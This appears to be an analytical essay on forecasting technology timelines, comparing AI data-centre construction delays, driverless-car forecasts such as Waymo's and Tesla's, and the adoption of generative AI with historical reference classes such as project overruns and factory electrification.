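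*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that IT cost overruns follow a power law. In the tail, the share of projects that cost more than x times their estimate is proportional to x^(−α). The 2025 paper puts α for IT at 0.92, so each doubling of x cuts that share to 2^(−0.92), or 53%, of its previous value. About half as many projects reach four times their estimate as reach twice their estimate, but their costs are twice as large relative to the estimate, so the rarer overruns add about as much to the average as the more common ones. When α is 1 or less, these contributions add up without limit and the theoretical mean is infinite. Real costs are finite because owners eventually run out of money, but the average of past projects is still a poor guide to the next one.

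Other types of project have the same problem as IT, but in a milder form. Among 269 hydroelectric dams in the 2019 report, the median cost overrun was 32% and the mean was 96%. One dam, at Višegrad in Bosnia, overran by 5,142%. Without it, the mean would have been about 77%.

The 2022 paper attributes the tail of IT overruns to dependencies between the parts of an IT system. A fault in one component forces changes in others, and occasionally the changes spread through the whole system. A computer simulation of this process produced a power law, so the process could explain the overruns, though other processes can also produce power laws.

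### Standard modules and one-off designs

Flyvbjerg and colleagues extend this idea to all 23 types. They define a module as a unit whose parts depend strongly on each other and only weakly on the parts of other units. A solar farm repeats one panel thousands of times. A faulty panel does not delay the rest, and a crew that has installed a thousand panels installs the next one quickly. Most nuclear plants are one-off designs, so crews meet many problems for the first time and a late component can stop work elsewhere. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) treats speed as the second factor, because laws, prices and managers are less likely to change during a one-year project than during a ten-year one.

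To test the theory, Flyvbjerg and colleagues classed solar, wind, power lines and pipelines as modular and everything else as "other". The modular projects overran by 12% on average and the others by 54%. The modular group's overruns also had a thinner tail, with an α of 2.63 compared with 0.97 for the rest.

This test is weaker than it looks. There is no good measure of modularity, as the paper acknowledges, and the four types it classed as modular are the four with the lowest overruns. Splitting the list there would have produced a large difference whatever the cause. Pipelines, which overran by 14%, count as modular, while roads, at 15%, count as "other". IT also makes up just over half of the "other" group, and without it the group's mean overrun falls to about 33%. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) found that IT was the only type with an α of 1 or less, so IT probably accounts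 for the infinite mean of the whole group. The modularity explanation is still plausible and fits solar and nuclear power well, but most of the evidence for it comes from the same ranking that suggested it.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues list data centres as a type of modular project for which they still need data. If data centres are modular, they should perform about as well as wind and solar farms. AI companies rarely publish budgets and final costs for individual sites, but they do announce dates, so schedules are easier to check than costs.

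### Abilene and Colossus 2

OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme involving OpenAI, the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The campus has eight buildings of about the same capacity. In March 2025 the builder, Crusoe (2025), announced that the first two would be "energized" in the first half of that year and that all eight would be complete in mid-2026, with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts (GW).

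The research group Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates IT power, which is the capacity available to the computing hardware and excludes cooling. The 1.2 GW at Abilene corresponds to 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives the dates on which buildings began running, set here against Crusoe's plan:

| Date | Planned IT power | Running | Buildings running |
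|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 206 MW | 0 MW | 0 |
| 26 September 2025 | 206 MW | 103 MW | 1 |
| 24 December 2025 | 206 MW | 206 MW | 2 |
| End of June 2026 | 824 MW | 412 MW | 4 |
| 10 September 2026 | 824 MW | 618 MW | 6 |
| 1 November 2026 | 824 MW | 824 MW (estimate) | 8 |

Crusoe began the first phase in June 2024, so it had planned about 13 months. The second building started running nearly six months late, a 45% overrun. Crusoe had planned about 15 months for the remaining six buildings, from March 2025 to the end of June 2026, and they took four months longer, a 26% overrun. The 26% is provisional because Oracle confirmed in September that six buildings were ready but gave no date for the other two, and Epoch AI estimated those dates from the pace of an earlier building.

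Most of this slippage disappears if we use a different announcement as the baseline. In October 2024 Crusoe's lawyers, Norton Rose Fulbright (2024), said only that the first two buildings would go live in 2025, and they did, a week before the year ended. Crusoe's own wording also shifted. In March 2025 it expected to complete the second phase in mid-2026, but by May it said that the buildings would be "energized" then, which need not mean that any chips were working. Converge Digest's *Crusoe Plans 900 MW Campus in Abilene to Support Microsoft Workloads* later gave the end of 2026 as the date for the full 1.2 GW. The project is on time if measured from the most recent announcement.

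Half of the Abilene campus was running on the day all of it was due to be. This is an advantage of repeated buildings, since a half-built nuclear reactor produces no power. It also means that forecasters have to choose between predicting the completion date and predicting how much computing power will be available on a given date. Abilene was finished four months late, and in mid-2026 OpenAI had only 50% of the computing power it had planned for.

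Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, built Colossus 2 in Memphis even faster, partly because it started with an existing warehouse. It began clearing land beside the warehouse at the end of February 2025 and projected that the site would reach 1 GW in 12 months. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that 200 MW was running after six months and that a gigawatt might be possible three months later. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts IT power at 239 MW in October 2025, 490 MW in early April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June. With Epoch AI's usual 40% added for cooling and other equipment, total power passed 1 GW between the last two dates. That was one to three and a half months later than projected, an overrun of 10% to 30%. Colossus 2 still reached 1 GW in less than 16 months, while the average dam in the 2019 report took more than eight years.

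### Five forecasts of the first gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast the month in which each of five sites would pass 1 GW of total power. Those forecasts can be scored against Epoch AI's later site pages, including *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (Indiana), *Meta Prometheus* (Ohio) and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (Fayetteville, Georgia). The dates below assume that total power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, depending on the site.

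| Site | Forecast | Passed 1 GW | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | April to June 2026 | 1 to 3½ months |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | not by late November 2026 | at least 8 months |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 (projected) | 7 to 14 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimate) | 3 months |

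All five were late. Fayetteville is a doubtful case, because Epoch AI had called it "borderline 1 GW" and the campus may just be smaller than expected. The measurements are also rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size is enough to move some of these dates by months.

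Epoch AI was not raising money for any of these sites, so it had no obvious reason to give early dates. But it relied partly on timelines in permits and company statements, so its dates could reflect the companies' optimism or salesmanship.

The percentage by which a project slips depends heavily on whether the forecaster divides the delay by the project's total expected duration or by the time remaining. Abilene's three-month delay is 12% of the 26 months that the site should have taken from land clearing to 1 GW, but 34% of the nine months that remained when Epoch AI made its forecast. A forecaster who adds 12% to the time remaining on a half-built site will add far too little.

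### Buildings, power and chips

The delay at Prometheus comes from power. Meta put many of its chips in large weatherproof tents, which it can erect quickly. By the end of August 2026, all twelve tents in the northern part of the campus looked finished, but none was running because the gas plants meant to supply them were not ready. Epoch AI expects the last six to wait for power until the third quarter of 2028.

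News reports describe similar trouble elsewhere. *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* (Skibell, 2026) reports a problem with the utility. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a formal warning about energy delays at another Stargate site. Permits can also delay a site before construction begins. *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026) reports that a state permit freeze could delay the investment decision on a gas-powered site for Microsoft into 2027.

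Many developers now build their own gas plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reports that at least three of Stargate's seven US sites are doing so. This may well be faster than waiting, but it makes the opening date depend on finishing a power plant, and fossil-fuel plants have overrun their schedules by 36% on average.

The delay at Abilene is harder to explain. The third and fourth buildings looked complete in late March 2026, and Epoch AI counted them as operational in its April report. On 22 April, Oracle said that 200 MW was running, which meant only the first two buildings, and Epoch AI moved its estimate for the other two to late May. The delay could have come from installing chips, connecting them or testing the power supply, none of which is visible in satellite images.

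The same limitation affects the whole dataset. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, and postpones the date if cooling or power equipment is visibly missing. A building that has power but lacks chips would therefore be recorded as running. The site data are good evidence that power causes delays, but they can't rule out delays caused by a lack of chips.

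### Which class fits

New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene passed 1 GW between 7% and 30% late, measured from the start of construction, and Crusoe's two phases at Abilene slipped by 45% and 26%. These delays are close to the averages for wind farms (22%) and fossil-fuel plants (36%), worse than those for solar farms and power lines, and better than those for nuclear plants. The comparison is biased in favour of the data centres, because Flyvbjerg and Budzier measured from the decision to build, whereas several of the data-centre forecasts were made when construction was well under way.

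IT projects seem the wrong reference class for AI data centres, even though data centres are full of chips. The worst IT overruns come from projects to develop and install systems whose parts all affect one another. The buildings at Abilene are largely independent, and the first ran for months while crews were still working on the others. The chips within a building do share one network, so some of the IT risk may remain there.

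Forecasting the parts of a data centre separately is probably better, using the reference class of buildings for the halls and that of power plants for the turbines. If a hall's shell, power and chips each have an independent 80% chance of being ready by the planned date, the hall has only a 51% chance of being ready by then.

The five sites are a small, non-random sample. Epoch AI picked them from 13 because they were about to pass 1 GW, which excludes any site already in serious trouble. Even its current list of 99 data centres includes a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of being completed. Wider surveys give a worse picture. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed* (Patrizio, 2026) reports the warning in its title. *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (정, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that at least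 47 large American projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval in 2026, with power, permits and financing among the causes. That count is not a base rate, because it comes without the total number of projects.

Despite these problems, the forecast dates probably do tend to be too early. If each site were equally likely to be early or late, all five would be late only one time in 32, although the sites are not fully independent because they share suppliers and a forecaster. It is also reasonable to expect a site well under construction to slip by months rather than years. However, five sites, like TIE's seven light-rail schemes, are too few to show how bad the worst cases are.

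None of this applies to a site that has only been announced. OpenAI planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. A record of completed buildings would count Microsoft's halls when they open but leave out OpenAI's cancelled expansion.

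## Driverless cars: forecasts since 2012 and what followed

The companies that promised driverless cars in the 2010s did not yet know how to make one safe enough to carry the public, whereas the builders of a data centre know that it will work once it has power and chips, so they are mostly uncertain about the date. Many AI products today are in a similar position to those cars, and enough of the dates promised for driverless cars have passed for a forecaster to score the promises.

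### Ten forecasts

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, made one of the earliest forecasts in September 2012, when California's governor visited the company to sign a law on driverless cars. Ford and the ride-hailing company Lyft made forecasts in 2016, and Elon Musk has made several for Tesla. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published more cautious forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also records Tesla's 2025 promises and those of Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project.

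| Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Brin: ordinary people will be able to ride in driverless cars within five years | Three years late. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a high-volume fleet of driverless taxis without steering wheels in 2021 | Missed. Ford gave up on its partner Argo AI in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft: driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Missed |
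| September 2016 | Zimmer: private car ownership will all but end in major US cities by 2025 | Missed |
| October 2016 | Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| January 2018 | Brooks: no driverless taxi in a major US city with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032 | Wrong by about eight years, on a plain reading |
| January 2018 | Brooks: no such taxis in ten major US cities before 2025, or in 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028 | The first half held. The second is still open |
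| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Missed. Tesla started a service in 2025 with about 30 cars |
| October 2025 | Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Missed. By November he was promising only to double the fleet |
| 2025 | Waymo: five more US cities in 2026 | Met by September 2026 |

Of the company forecasts in this table, only Waymo's came true on time. It was also the easiest to make, since Waymo had been running driverless taxis for five years and was predicting, a year ahead, more of the service it already offered.

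Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by about 2017. Eighteen fell due by the end of 2025 and, by his scoring, none had come true even late. These 18 forecasts all depended on the same technology, so they are closer to one failure than to 18 independent ones. If they had been independent and each had had a 15% chance, all 18 would have failed only about 5% of the time (0.85¹⁸), which would suggest a base rate below 15%. Brooks also collected the forecasts to show how strong the hype was, so his list probably leaves out the more careful executives.

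Brooks's own forecasts were easier to get right. Most say something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they can fail only if the technology arrives early, whereas the executives' forecasts could fail only if it arrived late. When it did arrive early, in San Francisco, Brooks acknowledged that Waymo's service "looks and feels like" the one he had expected no sooner than 2032. He did not count it as fully driverless, because the cars can get help from remote staff and don't always stop exactly where the passenger wants.

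The score therefore depends on how often the cars need that help. Brooks reported a belief that they needed it every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses newer figures from California's regulator, which show 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles. That is about one every 200 miles, or four per 100 rides. The count may miss advice that a car receives without stopping, but it seems fair to call a taxi driverless when at least 96% of its rides have no such stop.

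The meaning of "self-driving car" has shifted. Brooks recalls that people once meant a family car that would take its owner anywhere, and now mean a taxi that works within a mapped area. Nobody sells a car of the first kind yet, so all the successes in the table count as successes only under the newer meaning.

The score also depends on when the forecaster calculates it. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" after the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. General Motors had just suspended its Cruise robotaxi service after one of the cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. It closed Cruise in December 2024. But Waymo kept operating and gave 15 million rides in 2025.

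### Deployment in late 2026

*Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 15 US cities at the end of October 2026. Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet, reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars, including over 1,200 in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles, about 50 in Houston and only a few dozen in some newer cities.

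A city can also join the list weeks before everyone there can ride. In early September, Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that Waymo was gradually admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Six weeks later, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in San Diego and Tampa could hail a car.

Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50% more than a year earlier. Based on Bloomberg's estimates, about 58% of Waymo's cars are in California. If the others were equally busy, Waymo gave roughly 600,000 rides a week nationally. Its growth looks stronger when measured by miles than by rides. Between the second and third quarters, its California mileage rose 18% while its rides there fell 3%, and by the third quarter its cars were driving 47.9% of their miles without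 a passenger.

Waymo's American rivals were far behind at the start of 2026. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied. Tesla's paying customers in Austin still rode with an employee in the front seat, and Tesla had not opened the service in any of the six other cities Musk had wanted to reach by the end of 2025.

The Chinese search company Baidu runs Apollo Go, which had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 (杨 2026, *百度Q3财报*). This count is not comparable with Waymo's 15 because it includes places such as London and Hong Kong, where Baidu is only testing. Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, compared with Waymo's 54 million in California alone.

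Waymo publishes the most detailed safety results. It calculates that over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had driving the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated. Waymo puts the first difference at 55 crashes, which implies about three for its cars and 58 for human drivers. Because there were so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. Deaths are too rare to compare, since human drivers would have caused only about three over this distance at the American average of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

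Waymo also did better than human drivers in an independent study, though by a smaller margin. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes the study, in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. It did worse than human drivers in Austin, but it had not yet opened to the public there and had probably driven few miles. Waymo drives only on urban roads that it has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so none of these figures would apply to a car that could go anywhere.

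In November 2026, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, put Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). That would be a reduction of roughly 90%, close to Waymo's result, but the figure is Baidu's description of its own product.

### Four milestones

Much of the confusion in the old forecasts came from treating several events as one. In October 2015 a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone through Austin in a Google car with no steering wheel. The public could not hail a driverless car near Phoenix until five years later, and Waymo did not reach ten cities until 2026, though a reader of the news in 2015 might reasonably have concluded that driverless cars had already arrived.

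| Milestone | Forecast | First reached | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on public roads | Tesla's coast-to-coast drive, due 2017 | 2015, by Google on a much shorter route | Not comparable |
| Public service in one city | Brin, due 2017 | 2020 | 3 years on a 5-year forecast (60%) |
| Large service in many cities | Ford, due 2021 | 2026, by Waymo | About 5 years on a 5-year forecast (100%) |
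| Majority of journeys | Lyft, due 2021 | Not reached | Over 5 years on a 5-year forecast (more than 100%) |

One forecast per row is not enough to establish a base rate. The table also makes Ford's and Lyft's forecasts look better than they were, because it counts a competitor's progress in their favor. A funder who had asked in 2016 whether Ford itself would succeed should have scored Ford's forecast as a failure. But the pattern makes sense, because each milestone required solving a different problem.

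A demonstration has to succeed only once, and the company can choose the route and the weather. A public service has to avoid accidents that are very rare even for human drivers. Waymo's comparison implies that people have a crash causing serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles. To be 95% confident that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 14 million miles (three times 4.7 million) without such a crash. A good demonstration provides almost no evidence of this, though simulations and minor collisions provide some before the cars have driven that far.

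Expanding to new cities is slower than copying software because each city needs cars, depots, maps and often permits, but the work is repetitive, like adding panels to a solar farm. Waymo took about five years to go from one city to five, then added roughly ten in ten months. It also forecast its expansion well, opening in the two cities it had promised for 2025 and the five it had promised for 2026.

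Waymo has been slower to meet a larger promise. When it raised $16 billion in February 2026, it said the money would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. It operated in six metropolitan areas at the time and had added about nine by the end of October. The difference may reflect incentives as well as difficulty, since Waymo made this promise while announcing an investment.

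Extrapolating Waymo's growth did not work either. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* suggested that at this rate they would probably reach a million by early 2026. In February 2026 there were a little over 400,000 a week. The extrapolation was an outside view only in the loose sense that Kokotajlo complained about.

Driverless cars are still very far from making a majority of journeys. Californians drive more than 300 billion miles a year, and Waymo accounted for about 0.04% of that distance in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo also has to show that it can make money. The Alphabet division that contains it lost $2.05 billion in the quarter on revenue of $372 million, though Waymo is not the division's only business.

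### The classes available in 2016

A forecaster in 2016 could have set aside the executives' predictions and looked at how earlier technologies had spread. Car features were an obvious reference class. General Motors sold its first cars with airbags in the 1970s, but American law required them in all new cars only from the late 1990s. Automatic gearboxes spread faster in the United States. They were introduced for the 1940 model year, and within 20 years most new cars there had one. Many Europeans were still buying manual cars in 2016, so the base rate for the same feature varies by country. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group funded by American insurers, estimated in 2012 that a new safety feature takes about three decades to reach nearly all cars on the road.

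Most of this delay comes from the slow replacement of old cars. Americans own about 280 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new vehicle were driverless from tomorrow, replacing half the fleet would take nearly nine years. This calculation was enough to rule out Zimmer's forecast about car ownership, unless people gave up their cars long before the cars wore out.

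Driverless taxis could still take over journeys sooner than this reference class suggests, because each one makes many more trips than a private car. Waymo's cars in California each gave about 24 rides a day in September. A small share of all vehicles could therefore provide a much larger share of journeys.

Using aviation as the reference class gives a more pessimistic forecast. Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in 1914, and an airliner carrying passengers landed automatically in 1965, but airliners still have two pilots. A forecaster using this class would have expected self-driving cars to need human supervision for another half-century. That was wrong, for two reasons that could have been identified at the time. A car that can't handle a situation can usually pull over, while an aircraft has to keep flying. An airline also spreads its pilots' pay over a hundred or more passengers,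 but a taxi driver's pay has to come out of one fare, so taxi companies gain far more by removing the driver.

Consumer software was the optimistic reference class. Its closest member to Waymo is Uber, which also sells rides and went from its first city in 2010 to 100 cities in about four years. Uber could grow that fast because its drivers already owned cars and knew how to drive.

| Class | Forecast, counting from a first service in 2020 | Record by late 2026 |
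|---|---|---|
| Car features | Most of the fleet in the 2040s | Too early to tell, but no sign of anything faster |
| Aviation | A human operator on board until at least the 2060s | Wrong from the start |
| Consumer software | About 100 cities by 2024 | 3 cities at the end of 2024, and 15 in October 2026 |

The reference class of car features did best, though mainly because its forecast is so distant that it has hardly been tested. The class also fits the private driverless cars people had in mind in 2016 better than the driverless taxis that followed.

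A forecaster could not have used any of these records to predict that the first service would open in 2020, because they all count from the first sale of a working product, and in 2016 nobody had a driverless car to sell. The forecaster would have needed a separate class for the stage before the first sale, such as research projects that had produced a successful demonstration but no product, including those that never produced one.

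### AI systems without wheels

There is a good case that very little of this applies to an AI system that runs on a computer, and that consumer software is the right reference class after all. Such a system reaches people through phones and laptops they already own, so a company does not have to buy 50 cars to enter Houston, although it still needs chips and power, as the data-centre delays show. Testing is much quicker, since a developer can run a million trial conversations without waiting for cars to drive millions of miles. Failures also do less harm. Someone who gets a bad draft of an email can delete it, so the developer, unlike Cruise, can release an unreliable product and improve it while people use it.

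When an AI system's mistakes do little harm, it is mainly because somebody is checking its work. Since 2015, Tesla has sold software that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, and its spread did not depend on making cars driverless. A chatbot whose user reads every answer is more like that software than like a Waymo taxi. The AI equivalent of a driverless taxi is a system that approves payments, treats patients or runs a power grid without anyone reviewing each decision. Such a system, like a driverless car, needs to handle rare cases well, and a successful demonstration is poor evidence that it will.

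Each argument seems right about a different kind of product, so a forecaster has to estimate how much harm an unnoticed mistake would do. Forecasts based on driverless cars are probably far too pessimistic for an assistant that suggests changes to a document. Driverless cars are a better guide than the spread of phone apps for an agent that acts alone where mistakes do serious harm, although faster testing should still shorten the delay.

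Companies may try, as Waymo did, to keep people on call for cases the system cannot handle. This works only while those cases arrive at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, and many sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests came faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions across the city. Thousands of copies of one AI agent could overwhelm their human reviewers in the same way, so a company with only enough reviewers for an average day may have to delay wider deployment until its agents need less help when many problems occur at once.

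## Generative AI at work and the spread of earlier technologies

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Most users check what it produces, so it did not have to pass the long safety tests that held back driverless cars. By August 2026, 60.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used it, but workers used it for only 5.3% of their total working hours, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The share of people using it suggests a comparison with smartphones, but the share of working hours looks more like the early history of the electric motor, which took decades to change how factories worked.

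### Factory electrification

*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) used the electric motor to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first use of electricity to drive factory machines to about 1883. *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* (Atack and Bateman) gives the horsepower of electric motors in American factories. Dividing these figures by Devine's totals for all factory drives puts motors at 0.3% of capacity in 1889, 5% in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Motors therefore took about 36 years to go from their first use in a factory to half of all capacity.

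In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to them. At first, owners who bought an electric motor put it where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and eventually put a motor on every machine, which let them rearrange the factory to suit the work. David found that this last change was strongly associated with a surge in productivity in the 1920s. According to Devine, manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards.

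David's main explanation for the delay was that it didn't pay to replace factories that still worked (1990, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*). The price of electricity also mattered. By 1891 engineers had calculated that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but steam was still cheaper in large plants. By David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year from 1892 to 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Many owners were probably right to wait for the first twenty years. Some of the 36 years was therefore due to the product still being expensive and unfinished, and a forecaster who blames all of it on slow organisations will overestimate the delay for a product that is already cheap.

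### Adoption lags since 1779

Electricity is one case, and David picked it because it was slow. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, built a much larger class from 15 technologies in 166 countries. They estimated that countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention on average, or 45 years in the version published in 2010. This lag was 4.3 years shorter on average for technologies invented ten years later.

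These lags measure the time until a country starts using a technology, not the time until it becomes common. Comin and Hobijn usually had no record of when use began, so they inferred the date from how growth in use slowed as the technology aged. They also averaged rich and poor countries. They estimate that steamships, which they date to a patent of 1788, arrived in the United States in 1813 and in Nigeria in 1959. Differences between technologies still explained three times as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries, so a forecaster should take the most care in choosing the right technologies.

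Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies, the oldest from 1779, and found an average lag of 41 years. Some of their results are:

| Technology | Invented | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
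| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Newer technologies tend to spread faster, but the date of invention doesn't reliably predict how fast any one of them will spread. Electric cars, personal computers and mobile phones are all dated to 1973 here, yet electric cars took more than twice as long to spread as the other two. The figure for 4G also makes its spread look faster than it was, because it counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Extending the trend gives impossible results, since a lag that starts at the personal computer's 14 years and shrinks by 4.3 years a decade would be minus seven years for a technology invented in 2022.

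Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries. A forecaster can therefore use these technologies' lags to estimate how long a successful technology takes to arrive, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

### Computers, smartphones and generative AI

Personal computers, the internet and smartphones are the obvious reference class for fast adoption. The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults had a smartphone in 2011, four years after the first iPhone, and 81% had one in 2019.

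Harvard's tracker draws on a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They calculate that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took, about four years from the release of ChatGPT compared with twelve from IBM's first personal computer in 1981. The ratio is still about three if the count starts from the 1973 date for computers and from 2020, when OpenAI released its earlier model GPT-3, for generative AI.

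Generative AI spread quickly partly because the earlier technologies had already spread, which makes the comparison less impressive than it sounds. IBM's computer cost more than $1,500, while ChatGPT was free to anyone with a phone or a computer.

| Class | Record | Forecast for generative AI, counting from November 2022 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | 5% of drive capacity after 16 years, 53% after 36 | 5% of work hours in 2038, half in 2058 | 5.3% of work hours |
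| Personal computers at work | About 44% of workers after 12 years | 44% of workers in 2034 | 40.5% of workers |
| Smartphones | 35% of adults after 4 years, 81% after 12 | 35% of adults in 2026, 81% in 2034 | 60.8% of adults under 65 |

Generative AI is ahead of all three classes, even electrification, where the comparison uses hours of work instead of numbers of users. It reached 5% about four times as fast as the electric motor. Dividing the rest of the motor's history by four as well would put generative AI in half of all work hours by about 2031, but David warned against this kind of forecast. He had found that computers in the 1980s and 1990s and factory motors before 1914 grew at almost exactly the same rate, about 26% a year, and he thought the match was probably a coincidence. He believed the later path of computers depended on private and public decisions that nobody had yet made.

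The latest figures are also a reason for caution. The quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* tracks the share of employed people who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" That share rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, but the tracker's August figure was only 40.5%. This could be the start of a plateau. However, the series also dipped in late 2024 before recovering, and Bick, Blandin and Deming, who produce it, have revised their estimates by similar amounts before. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) put overall use in August 2024 at 39%, while their current series for overall use gives 44.6% for the same quarter.

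### Why surveys of workers and firms disagree

Businesses appear to use AI much less than their workers do. The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks, and *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of them used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. These figures cover all kinds of AI, so they should be higher than figures for generative AI alone.

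Some of the gap comes from counting firms instead of people. In an economy with 99 firms of five people each and one firm of 505, if only the large firm uses AI, 1% of firms use it, but 50.5% of workers have an employer that does. If a fifth of the large firm's staff use it themselves, about 10% of workers use it. All three figures are correct, and any of them could be called the adoption rate. The real economy is similarly lopsided. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, shows that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce.

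The wording of the question matters at least as much. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". An accountant who drafted emails with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered no. Allen's figures imply that the share answering yes rose from about 5.7% to 9.6% in the year to September 2025. The bureau then asked about AI "in any of its business functions", and the share was about 18% by the end of the year. Adoption alone is very unlikely to explain a near doubling in three months. In manufacturing, where the old wording probably excluded most office work, the change raised the reported rate by 159%.

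The highest figure came from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives, which found in November 2025 that 78% of the workforce had an employer that used AI. Allen thought the gap between 18% and 78% was probably due mainly to the different weight each survey gives to large firms. That now looks doubtful, because *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the bureau's own answers by employment and got 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. Most of the rest presumably comes from differences in the questions and in who answered them. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI use, and that firms answering the Census Bureau may leave out minor uses.

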